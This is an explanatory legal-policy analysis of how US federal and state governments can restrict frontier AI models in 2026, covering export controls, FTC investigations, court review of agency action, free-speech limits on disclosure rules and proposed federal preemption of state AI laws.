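The June order created a voluntary system under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Mondaq, the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. That month, however, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech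 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A legal technology company sued, and members of Congress from both parties asked what legal basis the government had.

The episode shows that officials can halt a model quickly without an AI statute. It also shows why a statute would be better, since customers lost a service without clear criteria for when it would end. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. California's proposed shutdown power includes court review.

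The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can also act under existing law. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents without proving a violation, but it must prove one to win a contested case. Its powers are well suited to policing false safety claims, but much less suited to dealing with a dangerous model that a company has described honestly.

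### How courts limit regulators

A federal agency must explain its decisions, and a court can set aside one that is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags because the agency had not properly considered keeping the airbag requirement. An agency that dropped an AI safety rule without good reasons could lose in the same way. Courts generally judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

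Courts can uphold an agency's decision even when the evidence is thin. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The agency still has to admit what it doesn't know and explain why it acted anyway. Before ordering a shutdown, officials should record the model version, the evidence of danger, the less drastic measures they considered and the conditions for lifting the order.

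Wiblin expects developers to challenge California's plan on grounds of free speech, the state's reach beyond its borders, and due process. California could probably answer the due process objection. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials stop dangerous mining immediately, because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The objection about borders has been weaker since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cruel conditions in other states. But that case concerned sales in California, so an order to stop training a model in a Texas data centre would be more vulnerable than an order to stop offering it to Californians.

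Free speech law is the more serious difficulty, because it limits even disclosure rules, the mildest of the instruments. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the burden isn't excessive. Courts are stricter when a state requires businesses to give opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech. It also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

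A developer could argue that a compulsory assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise an opinion on a disputed subject. California would answer that it is asking whether a model can break into a computer, not what lawful speech the company should allow. The state's position is strongest for test results, incident logs and computing totals, and weakest for a compulsory estimate of how likely extinction is. To help their rules survive legal challenges, regulators should therefore ask for facts first and leave predictions optional where they can.

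### Whether Congress will displace the state laws

Congress can preempt (replace or block) state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump responded in December 2025 by directing the Justice Department, in an executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government would still need to argue that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for preemption again, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

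The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo audits twice a year, with a maximum penalty of $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, Lau and colleagues reported, the draft would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. State consumer protection and nuisance laws would probably survive because they don't specifically regulate AI.

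For people worried about catastrophe, this trade is better than a moratorium alone. The draft's audits would be more frequent than Illinois's and would apply nationwide. But the draft would also prevent California from adopting its shutdown power for three years, during which AI may change a great deal, unless Congress created an equivalent. A developer that considers the risk small might still accept the audits in return for a single set of rules.

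Federal preemption of state AI laws looked unlikely in early December 2026. Wiblin had heard in Washington that it was effectively ruled out before the new Congress, and he doubted that the new Congress would replace California's rules with much weaker ones. Democrats take the majority in January, and the technology coalition Chamber of Progress has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Trump could veto a strict federal law, and his vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A general counsel should therefore prepare for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January as written.
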